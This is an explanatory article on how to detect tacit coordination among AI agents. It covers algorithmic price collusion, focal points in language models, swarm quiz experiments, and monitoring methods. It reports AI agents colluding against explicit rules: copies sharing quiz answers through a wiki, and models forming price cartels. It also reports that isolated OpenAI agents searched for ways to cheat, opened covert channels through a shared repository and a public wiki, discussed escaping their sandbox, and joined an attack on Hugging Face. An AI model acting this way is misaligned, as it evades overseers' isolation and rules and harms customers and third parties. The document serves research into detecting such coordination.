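# Detecting tacit coordination among AI agents that do not communicate directly

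## What coordination without communication is

Tacit coordination happens when agents' choices fit together because each anticipates or responds to the others, even though they exchange no messages. Economists have long studied it in markets with few sellers, where rivals can keep prices high by watching one another. It matters for artificial intelligence because companies now let software set prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that over a third of the vendors of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their pricing by 2015. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, have since begun to set prices too. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Delta, which has announced that it uses generative AI to set some of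 its domestic fares.

Coordination becomes collusion when it benefits the agents or their owners at the expense of a third party or in violation of a rule. Much tacit coordination is harmless, as when two delivery robots learn to pass each other on the same side of a corridor. The term "collusion" does not imply wrongful intent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without claiming that the software has intentions.

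Collusion is hard to detect because agents can act alike for several reasons, only some of which involve coordination.

### Four ways to end up acting alike

Open agreement is the easiest form of coordination to recognise. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*, David Topkins and rival poster sellers on Amazon agreed to fix the prices of certain posters from about September 2013 to January 2014. They then wrote code instructing their pricing software to carry out the agreement. Topkins agreed to plead guilty and pay a $20,000 fine. The crime was the agreement, not the software, which was ordinary. In the formal charge, the Department describes commercially available programs that collect competitors' prices and apply whatever rules the seller sets.

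AI agents can make such agreements themselves if they have a way to talk. The company Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run simulated vending machines, and it lets several models compete at one location. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. The successor model, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times, rejected it and never took part. An agreement leaves messages for an investigator to find, but agents may not keep to it. In one test that the trade paper Vending Times covered, the agents could email each other under pseudonyms, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

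A hidden signal also carries a message, but inside an output that looks ordinary to an observer. Suppose two pricing agents treat any price ending in 7 as a proposal to charge more next week. Either agent can then send the proposal in a normal-looking price list. Ghaemi points out in *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* that market commentary could work the same way, since a remark about trading conditions can also be an invitation to follow a price rise.

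In tacit coordination there is no message, open or hidden. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) puts the boundary at the information used: explicit collusion may run through a side channel, while tacit collusion relies only on what is public in the market. The standard example comes from Calvano and colleagues, who had pairs of programs set prices against each other over and over. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. Each program could condition its price only on the two prices of the round before. The programs learned to charge more than competition would allow, and to answer a rival's price cut with a temporary cut of their own. That answer is what makes this coordination, because each seller's price depends on what the other has done. (Antitrust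 law mostly targets agreements, so collusion of this kind tends to fall outside it.)

Finally, agents that don't respond to each other can still act alike because of a common cause, such as shared costs, data, prompts or model weights. Two petrol stations that buy from the same refinery will raise their prices on the same morning when the refinery raises its own. This isn't coordination, because each station would have raised its price even if the other didn't exist.

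### A market with two sellers

To say anything exact about these cases it helps to have a market small enough to work out by hand. Calvano and colleagues used one that many later experiments have adopted, including those with language models. Two sellers offer similar products and set their prices at the same moment, round after round. Customers buy from one seller, from the other, or not at all. The share of customers who buy from seller 1 follows what economists call logit demand:

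$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two prices, 2 is the quality of each product, and the lone 1 in the denominator stands for the customers who buy nothing. The 0.25 sets how sensitive customers are to price; a smaller number would make them switch more readily. Each unit costs the seller 1, so seller 1 earns $(p_1 - 1)\,q_1$ per round.

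Consider a seller thinking about a slightly higher price. It gains a little on every customer who stays and loses its whole margin on every customer who leaves. The two effects cancel when

$$p - 1 = \frac{0.25}{1-q}$$

If both sellers satisfy this condition, neither can gain by changing its own price alone. This happens at a price of 1.4729, called the competitive price or Nash price. Each seller then serves 47.1% of the customers, so the margin is 0.25 divided by 0.529, or 0.473.

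Now let the two prices move together. A seller that raises its price no longer loses customers to its rival, only to the option of buying nothing, so fewer leave. The balance becomes

$$p - 1 = \frac{0.25}{1-2q}$$

and the solution is 1.925. This is the monopoly price, the one that maximises the sellers' joint profit.

If the rival charges 1.925, the most profitable reply for a single round is to undercut to about 1.66.

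| Situation | Seller's price | Rival's price | Seller's share | Seller's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both competitive | 1.473 | 1.473 | 47.1% | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both at monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 36.5% | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Best undercut | 1.662 | 1.925 | 62.2% | 0.412 | 0.201 |

Monopoly pricing harms customers. Compared with the competitive price, it raises the share who go without the product from less than 6% to 27%, and the rest pay about 0.45 more.

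Researchers need a way to place a result between these two extremes, and the usual one is the collusion index, Δ. Calvano and colleagues define it on profits:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}$$

where π is the average profit per seller, $\pi_N$ the competitive profit and $\pi_M$ the monopoly profit. Zero means competition and one means full monopoly profit. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80, which is roughly where pairs of patient LLM agents settled in the experiments of Keppo and colleagues. Each then serves 40.8% of customers and earns 0.3266, so Δ is 0.1037 divided by 0.1146, or about 0.91.

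Some papers, such as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), compute the same kind of index from prices instead of profits. The two versions shouldn't be compared directly. Profit barely changes near its peak, so sellers can collect nine tenths of the gain from collusion while their prices are still some distance below the monopoly price. A price of 1.80, for example, is only 72% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

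### Why a high price can last without an agreement

When both sellers charge 1.925, either one could earn 0.412 instead of 0.337 by undercutting the other, a gain of 22%. Each would do so in a market that opened only once, so the table seems to show that high prices should collapse.

Repetition changes this. Suppose each seller follows a simple rule: charge 1.925 as long as both have always charged it, and charge 1.473 forever after any undercut. No one needs to announce the rule. A seller only has to expect that the other behaves this way. To four digits, the arithmetic for a seller tempted to undercut goes like this:

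- The undercut brings 0.4117 in place of 0.3375, a single gain of 0.0742.
- In every later round the seller earns 0.2229 in place of 0.3375, a loss of 0.1146 each time.
- Let δ be the weight a seller puts on the next round compared with this one, so that a δ of 0.5 makes a dollar next round worth fifty cents now. All the later rounds together then weigh δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which sums to δ/(1−δ).
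- The undercut fails to pay if 0.1146 × δ/(1−δ) is at least 0.0742. That requires δ/(1−δ) to be at least 0.648, which means a δ of at least 0.39.

In general form the patience condition is

$$\delta \geq \frac{\pi_D - \pi_M}{\pi_D - \pi_N}$$

with $\pi_D$ for the profit from the best undercut. Calvano and colleagues put the threshold for this game at about 40%. It is not a demanding requirement. Experimenters commonly set δ to 0.95, and at that value the future losses outweigh the gain from undercutting about 29 times over.

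The threat is also believable. Once both sellers charge 1.473, neither can earn more by changing its price alone, so neither gains by abandoning the punishment. The argument fails if the sellers know which round is last. An undercut in that round can't be punished later, so nothing deters it, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

Sellers need more patience to hold a higher price. Keppo and colleagues prove this in a simplified model with linear demand, and the same pattern appears in the logit game, where holding 1.80 instead of 1.925 takes a δ of only about 0.26. The model of Keppo and colleagues also requires an undercutter to drop all the way to the competitive price. With that restriction, the δ needed to hold the monopoly price in the logit game would be 0.21, which understates the temptation to undercut because a real seller can stop at 1.66.

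Tacit collusion depends on visibility as much as patience, because a rival can't punish a price cut it doesn't notice. Keppo and colleagues extend the condition to a rival that detects an undercut with some probability. In the logit game, the required δ rises from 0.39 when the rival always notices to 0.56 when it notices half the time and 0.87 when it notices one time in ten. Public prices let customers shop around, but they also make tacit collusion easier to sustain.

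The condition establishes that a high price can last, but not that sellers will find one or which of the many sustainable prices they would pick. Focal points (options that stand out to everyone) can play a part in that choice. Permanent punishment is just the simplest rule to analyse. The programs of Calvano and colleagues punished for a limited time and then raised their prices again.

### The same prices with no coordination

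The two-seller market also shows that a common cause can produce prices that look like tacit coordination. If the unit cost rises from 1 to 1.20 for both sellers and both keep competing, the competitive price rises from 1.47 to about 1.65. An observer who still believed the cost was 1 would place that price 39% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), pairs of learning programs with an actual cost of 1 reached an average price of 1.646, which is 38% of the way. The two cases are practically identical on price alone, but only the second involves an overcharge.

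A common cause can also harm customers. Calvano and colleagues mention "collusion by mistake", a route to high prices in which each seller's software estimates demand without taking competitors into account and so underestimates how many customers a price rise would drive away. In an extreme version, both sellers run the same program, which tries the same prices in the same weeks. Whenever seller 1 tests a higher price, seller 2 does too, so few customers switch and the records show only a mild fall in sales. Each program then picks the price that maximises profit on the demand curve estimated from these misleading records. That curve describes demand when both prices move together, so the chosen price is 1.925, the full monopoly price (Δ = 1), even though neither program has ever reacted to the other.

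Keppo and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter to consumers whether anybody coordinated, since the elevated price harms them either way. They therefore judge outcomes, and in their experiments collusion means that prices converge and are above the competitive level. The second condition is needed because convergence alone is weak evidence. Two LLM agents told to care only about the current round also converged, at 1.472. But the mistaken twins would meet both conditions, so they would count as colluding.

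Calvano and colleagues use the word "collusion" only for high prices sustained by reward and punishment. They make this distinction with earlier experiments by Waltman and Kaymak in mind. In those experiments, learning programs chose how much to produce and restricted output, which raises prices. Programs with no memory and no concern for the future restricted output even more than far-sighted ones. Punishment can't deter such programs, so Calvano and colleagues suspect that the programs had failed to learn the best strategy.

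The outcome standard seems good enough for measuring harm, but it's a poor guide to what will happen next or what would help. If one of the mistaken twins ever tests a lower price by itself, it discovers the extra 22% and keeps undercutting, and the high price starts to fall. If a seller in a tacitly collusive pair tries the same thing, the other cuts its price in return, and the first learns to go back up. Making the twins run their price tests in different weeks would correct their mistake, but it wouldn't affect sellers who punish each other. For any pair of similar agents, it is therefore useful to ask what the second would do if the first acted differently. How well an observer can answer depends on what the observer can see.

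### Four kinds of access

An observer may have any of four things to work with:

- Records of behaviour, such as prices and their timing, show whether agents act alike and whether one agent's moves tend to follow another's.
- The ability to rerun the agents adds a direct test of response, because the observer can change one agent's action, hold everything else fixed and see whether the other reacts.
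- Written reasoning, the text a language model produces before it acts, adds the grounds the model gives for a choice, which may or may not be what produced it.
- Internal states, the numbers inside the model while it computes, could add evidence of considerations that never reach the text, though Keppo and colleagues caution that even the best current methods can't fully trace how a model gets from input to output.

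These work better in combination. Garra describes an experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer that used the first three. They measured how each LLM agent's price followed its rival's previous price, and searched the agents' written plans for mentions of price wars. Agents that priced higher wrote about concerns over price wars more often, but that wording could have been a coincidence. So the experimenters rewound finished simulations, added such a concern to an agent's plans and reran the market from that point, which resulted in higher prices.

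Calvano and colleagues note that firms typically don't disclose the details of the pricing software they use, so an outside investigator usually starts with only the prices.

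## How copies of a model settle on the same choice

Since many different high prices can last without an agreement, sellers still need some way to arrive at the same one. Thomas Schelling discussed such problems in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Two strangers who must find each other in a city, without having agreed on a place or time, may both go to the main train station at noon. Almost any other place would do if both went there, but the station works because it stands out to each of them and each can expect it to stand out to the other. Such an option is called a focal point, or Schelling point, and the quality that makes it stand out is called salience.

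In *The Nature of Salience* (1994), Mehta, Starmer and Sugden tested the idea on people. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, build on that work and distinguish three ways in which salience can bring two answers together:

- Primary salience is the tendency to give the same answer when nothing rewards a match. If you ask a roomful of people to name any colour, some of them will agree simply because their tastes are similar.
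- Secondary salience comes from beliefs about the other player. A person names the colour they expect others to name, even if their own favourite is different.
- Schelling salience comes from spotting an option that is uniquely suited to being the meeting point, whether or not it is anyone's favourite. The Eiffel Tower is such a place in Paris.

When Ballestero and colleagues asked language models for any positive number, 5.8% of the answers were 1, but that share rose to 78.8% when the models had to match another model's number.

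A match through primary salience is a false positive for coordination because it results from a common cause, such as shared training data. Only secondary and Schelling salience involve anticipating the other agent.

### Measuring agreement

The standard measure is the chance that two randomly chosen agents gave the same answer. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden called it the coordination index, and Ballestero and colleagues call it the agreement rate. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) call it title match, because the answers in their experiment are wiki page titles.

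Suppose ten copies of a model each name a city, and five say Paris, three London and two Tokyo. With $p_t$ for the share of answers that equal $t$, the agreement rate is the sum of the squared shares:

$$\sum_t p_t^2 = 0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$$

This slightly overstates agreement in a small sample because the same copy can be drawn twice and match itself. The coordination index excludes those draws. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of different copies, 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 agree, so the index is 28/90, or about 0.31. With hundreds of answers, the two versions give nearly the same result.

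The index is 1 if every copy gives the same answer and $1/m$ if the answers spread evenly over $m$ options. An index of 0.38 would therefore be close to chance with three options but far above it with a hundred. Some researchers multiply the index by $m$ so that random choice scores 1 for any number of options.

A model whose copies usually agree with each other can still rarely match a different model. The agreement rate between two different models is found by multiplying their probabilities for each answer and adding the products, instead of adding the squares of one model's probabilities. Suppose a second model says Paris 20% of the time and Tokyo 80%. Two copies of it agree at a rate of 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68, but it agrees with the first model, which says Paris 50% of the time and Tokyo 20%, at a rate of only 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.26.

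### Separating likeness from strategy

An agreement rate doesn't show why agents agreed, so Ballestero and colleagues asked the same 12 open questions (name a city, a flower, a letter of the alphabet) under three sets of incentives. In the picking treatment, any valid answer was acceptable. The coordination treatment rewarded an answer only if it matched an unseen player's, and the divergence treatment rewarded it only if it differed. They asked 16 language models each question 50 times per treatment, for a total of 28,800 answers. They also put the questions to 301 people, each in one treatment.

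| Who is paired | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Average over all pairs of models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The treatments differ almost only in the incentive, so the picking column measures how similar the copies are, and changes from it measure strategy. Copies of a model respond to incentives in both directions, which shows some coordination. But most of their agreement occurs without any reward for it, so an observer who saw two copies agree 72% of the time would be mostly wrong to attribute it all to coordination.

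The split between likeness and strategy depends on the wording of the instructions. Instructions for the two rewarded treatments included the phrase "think thoroughly", but those for the picking treatment did not. When Ballestero and colleagues added the phrase to the picking treatment, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45% among the 14 models still available. Copies of those models agreed 73% of the time in the coordination treatment, so the part due to strategy grows from about 16 points to about 28. A baseline for likeness is therefore reliable only to the extent that it matches the conditions under which the agents normally work.

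Models also differ widely in ways the averages don't show. Copies of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet agreed less often when matching was rewarded (79%) than when it wasn't (89%). Google's Gemma 3 27B had rates of 92%, 92% and 93%, so the incentive had almost no effect. Even when told to differ, two copies nearly always gave the same answer.

In theory, choosing differently from another player should be easier than matching it. An agent that picks at random among $n$ options avoids the other player's choice $(n-1)/n$ of the time, whatever the other player does. With the 26 letters of the alphabet, it would differ 96% of the time and match only one time in 26. Copies of a model instead find matching easier, because they share their reasoning as well as their favourites. If both are told to avoid the obvious city, they reason the same way and pick the same less obvious one.

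Ballestero and colleagues tried several ways to break this likeness:

- They had models write out up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random. Copies then agreed 12% of the time, so the models were capable of doing better than 27%.
- They raised the temperature, the setting that makes a model's word choices more random. Agreement fell in every treatment, but people still did better at differing and models still did better at matching.
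- They gave each copy a persona modelled on one of the human participants. This moved the models towards human behaviour without closing the gap.
- They told each model that the other player was an identical copy. That raised agreement by 1.7 points when matching paid and lowered it by 2.0 points when differing paid, which is very little for information that ought to be decisive.

The models' written reasoning suggests far more strategy than their choices do. The share of texts containing strategic reasoning about salience was 68 points higher in the coordination treatment than in the picking treatment, while agreement was 14 points higher. A model can write a sound argument about what the other player will choose and still give the answer it would have given anyway.

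Likeness has costs even when nobody is coordinating. Ballestero and colleagues work through a labour market in which two firms use AI agents to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each agent can study either CVs or letters, which are equally informative. If one agent reads CVs and the other letters, 73% of the people each firm hires are highly productive. If both read the same documents they make the same mistakes, and the figure drops to 69%. The agents would do better to differ, and the divergence results suggest that copies of one model would find that hard. (The same weakness makes a divergence task useful as an audit of how alike two agents are.)

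### Where people still do better

Models don't always coordinate well. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models two sets of multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The instructions were to pick an option, to guess what a partner would pick, or to coordinate with the partner. Models agreed more than people when told just to pick an option. Their lead narrowed in the other two conditions, and people clearly did better than models on the Nottingham questions.

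The difference seems to come from which options are salient to people and to models. People often converged on options with a shared cultural meaning. The models relied more on the structure of the list, and in Nottingham they favoured options that were central in some way. Prompting the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans brought them to the human level or above, while prompting them to pick the most salient option, or to reason through a list of salience principles, had little effect.

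More reasoning didn't help either, and sometimes made coordination worse. Aharon and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's open models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The larger model's logs contain long deliberations that end in an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option on the list. Taking the first option didn't coordinate the copies because the experimenters had shuffled the options between runs, so one copy's first option could be another's fourth.

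This probably explains much of the contrast with the 72% that Ballestero and colleagues found. Their questions were open-ended, so there was no list to shuffle, and copies received identical text. Aharon and colleagues also used several model families in their main comparison, and agreement rose substantially when they used models from only one. Copies coordinate best when they receive the same input, which two agents working for different companies on different data may not.

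In these games both players want the same outcome. Aharon and colleagues also used a bargaining game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Two players divide discs on a board, and each wants more discs, but both are penalized for any disc they both claim. Every way of dividing the discs is a stable outcome, so the players need a focal division. When paired with the recorded choices of human players, GPT-oss-120B performed about as well as a strategy that gives each disc to the nearest player. This game is closer to the position of rival sellers, so it matters that focal points still work when interests are partly opposed.

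### A quiz in which copies must guess the same page

Agreeing on a city harms nobody. Tan and colleagues built a game in which agreement lets copies break a rule, and in which the number of copies can vary from 2 to 128. It works like this:

- All copies take the same four-question quiz, one question per round. Each question asks for the share of workers in construction jobs in some US state, and the true values are random numbers that no model could know.
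- Each copy has private notes with the answers to two of the questions. In every round, half the copies hold the answer (the holders) and the other half lack it (the seekers).
- The copies share a wiki with no search function and no list of pages. In each round a copy may add text to one page, then read one page, and then it must answer. It can open a page only by typing the exact title.
- The prompt states that sharing answers with other agents, or using theirs, is not allowed. It mentions that "anyone taking this quiz" can edit the wiki, and never that the others are copies of the same model.

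A seeker can therefore find an answer only by thinking of the same title as a holder who posted it. Each seeker has one chance per round, and the collusion rate is the share of chances in which the seeker reads the value on a page where another copy wrote it and then answers correctly. A game with four copies has eight chances, so two such answers make a rate of 25%. Bigger games have more chances, but that alone doesn't raise the rate, because it is calculated per chance rather than per game.

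The posted answer is a message, but the game tests tacit coordination because the agents must choose where to write it and where to look for it.

Averaged over the five models that played at every size, the collusion rate rose from 17% with 2 copies to 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. The models differed enormously:

| Model | 2 copies | 16 copies | 128 copies | Predicted from pairs, 16 copies | Predicted from pairs, 128 copies |
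|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.0% | 38.4% | 45.8% | 37.3% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 58.4% | 86.5% | 56.2% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.5% | 22.0% | 42.2% | 31.3% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 3.1% | 12.7% | 2.1% | 9.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.5% | 73.2% | 93.2% | 72.3% | 79.0% |

Model size doesn't explain the differences in collusion. The largest Qwen model colluded least, mainly because its holders posted their answers in only 3–7% of rounds, against 86–96% for the 4B and 8B models. Once copies of the 8B model saw an answer, they used it 98–99% of the time, despite the rule.

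### Predicting a swarm from two copies

The rise with numbers follows mostly from arithmetic. A seeker reads one title, and it needs only one holder to have posted there. Let π be the chance that a single holder has posted the answer under the title a given seeker reads. With $h$ holders acting independently, the chance that at least one has done so is

$$1-(1-\pi)^h$$

Tan and colleagues measured π for each seeker in games with two copies, averaged this expression over the seekers, and multiplied the average by how often a seeker uses an answer it finds.

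The averaging matters because seekers look under different titles. Suppose half of them look under a popular title that 50% of holders use, and the rest look under titles that no holder uses. With one holder, 25% of all seekers find the answer. With four holders, 47% do, because 94% of the seekers who look under the popular title succeed. With 64 holders, the share is 50%, and adding more holders can't raise it because the other half of seekers look under unused titles.

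The full prediction also accounts for guesses. Copies of some models post made-up numbers for questions they can't answer, and other copies accept them. In swarms of 16, copies of Qwen3-4B repeated another copy's wrong number in 22% of the cases where they could have. If the prediction ignored guesses, it would be up to 34 points too high for Qwen3-14B.

The method works well for swarms of up to 16 copies. Across 50 such swarms, the median error was about 1.3 points and the largest was 9.3, with nothing fitted to the swarms. Pairs can therefore be used to predict, with little compute, what a moderately larger group would do. They must get exactly the prompt the swarm will get, because small changes affect which choice stands out. For example, removing one irrelevant value from Qwen3-8B's private notes raised the share of copies choosing the most common title in pairs from 46.5% to 61.5%.

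In larger swarms the prediction becomes less reliable and is usually too low. With 128 copies, Gemma reached 93%, 14 points above what its pairs implied. Tan and colleagues attribute much of the excess to precedent, meaning that an option becomes salient because copies see what others have already done. A copy has far more to see in a large swarm than in a pair, since it may open a page that dozens of others have written on.

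Copies of Gemma that held an answer were more likely to post it after reading a crowded page. In games with 64 copies, they posted it 38% of the time if they had read a page with 16–31 notes before first holding the answer, and 68% of the time if the page had 32–63 notes. To test whether crowded pages simply attracted the copies most inclined to post, Tan and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment. They put real pages from 64-copy games into games with only two copies. The posting rate rose from 20% to 63%, close to the 67% in the large games. Notes that the experimenters wrote to imitate Gemma's had a much weaker effect.

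Qwen3-8B responded to precedent when it was the seeker, the copy that needed an answer. In 100 pairs, 72 of the copies that held the first answer found only their own note on the page they read, and 23 of these later stopped using the wiki when they needed an answer. None of the 28 that found another note stopped. In a large swarm almost every popular page has notes, so the share of seekers that stopped using the wiki fell from 23% in pairs to 1% with 128 copies. Accounting for this raises the predicted rate at 128 copies from 75% to 86%, compared with a measured 87%.

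Precedent is the clearest evidence of coordination in these games, because a copy's behaviour changes with what other copies did. It is harder to tell whether the initial choice of title is coordination. A copy might restate the question as its title because it expects others to do so, or because it would title any page that way. Tan and colleagues don't separate primary, secondary and Schelling salience, and their game has no equivalent of the picking treatment. Some titles could therefore match only because the copies are alike, though breaking the rule still requires one copy to post and another to use what it reads.

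It also matters that one match is enough, because adding copies makes it more likely that some of them meet but less likely that all of them do. Tan and colleagues cite work by Yuan and colleagues (2026) in which larger groups of language models coordinated worse because every agent had to select the same target in the same step.

### Forbidding it, and mixing models

Tan and colleagues ran 14 models in swarms of 16 with and without the rule against sharing. Removing the rule raised collusion in eight models, lowered it in two and left four about the same. With the rule in force, Gemma still colluded in 73% of its opportunities and Qwen3-8B in 62%. Gemma's rate fell by 11 percentage points when the rule was removed. By mentioning sharing, the rule may have prompted Gemma to collude, but the experiment can't establish that.

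Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded under the rule against sharing or using answers. Without the rule, its copies settled on the same title, posted all their values and colluded in 55% of the cases where they could. A test run only with the rule in place would have missed how readily these copies coordinate. Further runs with pairs suggest that the ban on sharing is what prevented collusion. With only that ban, Opus 4.6 still never posted, but with only the ban on using answers, it posted 57% of its own.

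The newer Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 rarely used the wiki in either case and hardly ever colluded. Across all 14 models, those with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and short reasoning, did not collude more.

If shared salience is the problem, using different models should help, and Tan and colleagues worked out by how much. Suppose a fraction $x$ of the swarm is Gemma and the rest Qwen3-8B, and let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the shares of each model's titles that equal $t$. Two copies drawn at random then match less often than the weighted average of the two pure swarms, by

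$$\text{gap} = x(1-x)\sum_t (p_t - q_t)^2$$

The gap can't be negative, and it is zero only if the swarm contains a single model or the two models choose titles in the same proportions. Qwen's most common title, the state's name followed by "construction occupation share", makes up 51% of its choices, and Gemma never uses it. Gemma's most common title, "Construction Employment Share", makes up 76% of its choices and 3% of Qwen's. Two Qwen copies match at a rate of 0.303, two Gemma copies at 0.640, and one of each at 0.054. The sum of squared differences is therefore 0.303 + 0.640 − 2 × 0.054 = 0.835. In an even mix the gap is a quarter of that, 0.209, so the predicted match rate is 0.262, compared with an average of 0.471 for the two models separately. Tan and colleagues measured 0.271 in a swarm with eight copies of each model.

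The effect on collusion was much smaller. That swarm colluded in 59.8% of chances, against a weighted average of 65.8% for the single-model swarms. Each model's copies still meet on their own pages and behave like a smaller swarm of that model alone. In a mix of four and four, Qwen's seekers colluded in 39.8% of chances, compared with 36.9% in a swarm of just four Qwen copies. Mixes of three models fell 9 to 16 points below their averages. Mixing models brought collusion below the average for the models involved, but swapping half of a Qwen swarm for Gemma copies would have left collusion slightly higher.

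It is unclear how far these rates apply to other settings. They come from one kind of quiz and a deliberately bare wiki, and the largest swarms used only open models of up to 32 billion parameters, with Qwen's reasoning mode switched off. The way a model is served can also affect its rate. In swarms of 16, Qwen3-32B colluded at 3.1% of opportunities on the researchers' own hardware and 9.2% through a commercial host that ran it at lower numerical precision. The newest Claude models' low rates may not hold in larger groups, because nobody has measured how strong models respond to precedent there.

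### Two places where isolated agents met

Tan and colleagues designed their game after two incidents in which OpenAI agents found each other without an experimenter arranging it. The agents met through tacit coordination, but then communicated openly by exchanging messages.

The better documented case began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. OpenAI meant the agents to be fully isolated from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal package repository, which didn't hide users' activity from one another. Many agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. While searching the repository for a way to cheat, they noticed traces of packages that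 other agents had fetched.

One agent then started a message board there. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had found it, and by 13 July about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another board had appeared about five hours before the main one, but agents used it far less.

These agents had an easier problem than the copies in the quiz, which had to guess a title without any clues. They all needed one shared resource and could see signs of one another in it, so their coordination was closer to following precedent than to finding a pure Schelling point. This suggests looking for coordination wherever supposedly separate agents can both leave traces and read them.

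The investigators could establish all this because they had OpenAI's internal records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. This was too much for people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small fraction of the communication, and earlier incidents during training were outside their remit.

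The second meeting place was DSEwiki, a mostly dormant German wiki for programmers. Sydney Von Arx of the safety nonprofit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd told Reuters that they found the activity in late August, without any leads, while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. According to *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), the team asked the Chinese model Kimi K3 what kinds of web software such agents might be able to write to. It suggested early wikis, among other things, and when asked for examples it named the software on which DSEwiki runs. If different models tend to choose some of the same places, as the 52% agreement between them in the coordination treatment would suggest, then asking one model where it would go is a reasonable way to look for another.

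The team could date the events from the public edits. In Willison's summary, agents made test edits on another wiki on 11 May and began posting to DSEwiki on 24 May. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits in a week, and stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst of edits at the start of July. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports a total of 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. Much of the content was answers to timed test questions.

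Other clues linked the agents to OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and that activity ended abruptly after visits linked to known OpenAI addresses. OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it, and told Reuters it was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face.

Others then used the posts to look for more agent activity. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller had his own AI agent search for the odd names and repeated phrases found on DSEwiki. He belongs to a group of volunteers who say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds are small, and much of the activity has no independent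 confirmation. The volunteers can read what the agents posted but mostly can't tell who ran them. The method also works only on agents that leave distinctive text.

How the agents settled on DSEwiki is unknown. Separate copies may each have come up with the same piece of old software and the same site, as copies in the quiz come up with the same title. Or a few may have arrived by chance and drawn in others that found their posts, since DSEwiki, unlike the wiki in the quiz, lists its pages. Willison also suggests that, because the agents were in training at the time, successful visits may have stored the location in the model's weights, so that later copies had it from the start. Earlier coordination would then be a common cause of the later copies' choices, which would be hard to distinguish from salience using the edit records alone.

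Experiments can at least show how easily agents meet without such help. Schmotz, Prinzhorn and colleagues published the *Schelling Atlas* in 2026 as *AI Agents Know Where to Find Each Other on the Web*. According to Tan and colleagues, Schmotz's team gave agents web access but no meeting place, and mapped where groups of 2, 3 and 10 ended up. A more direct test for DSEwiki, which only OpenAI could run, would be to start fresh copies of the OpenAI model from a version saved before May and see whether they go to the same wiki.

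## How learning algorithms come to hold prices up

Copies of a language model can coordinate because training has already made the same options stand out to each of them. The pricing programs studied by Calvano and colleagues start with no such shared tendency and no information about demand or their rival. They reach high prices by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of rounds.

### One step of Q-learning

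A Q-learning program keeps a table with one row for every situation it can face and one column for every action it can take. The number in a cell, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the total profit from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and choosing as well as possible afterwards, with later rounds weighted less. After each round the program updates the one cell it has just used:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

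In the two-seller market, the symbols have these meanings:

- $s$ is the pair of prices from the previous round, and $a$ is the price the program now charges.
- $\pi$ is the profit it earns in this round.
- $s'$ is the situation it faces next, and $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the highest number in that row of the table.
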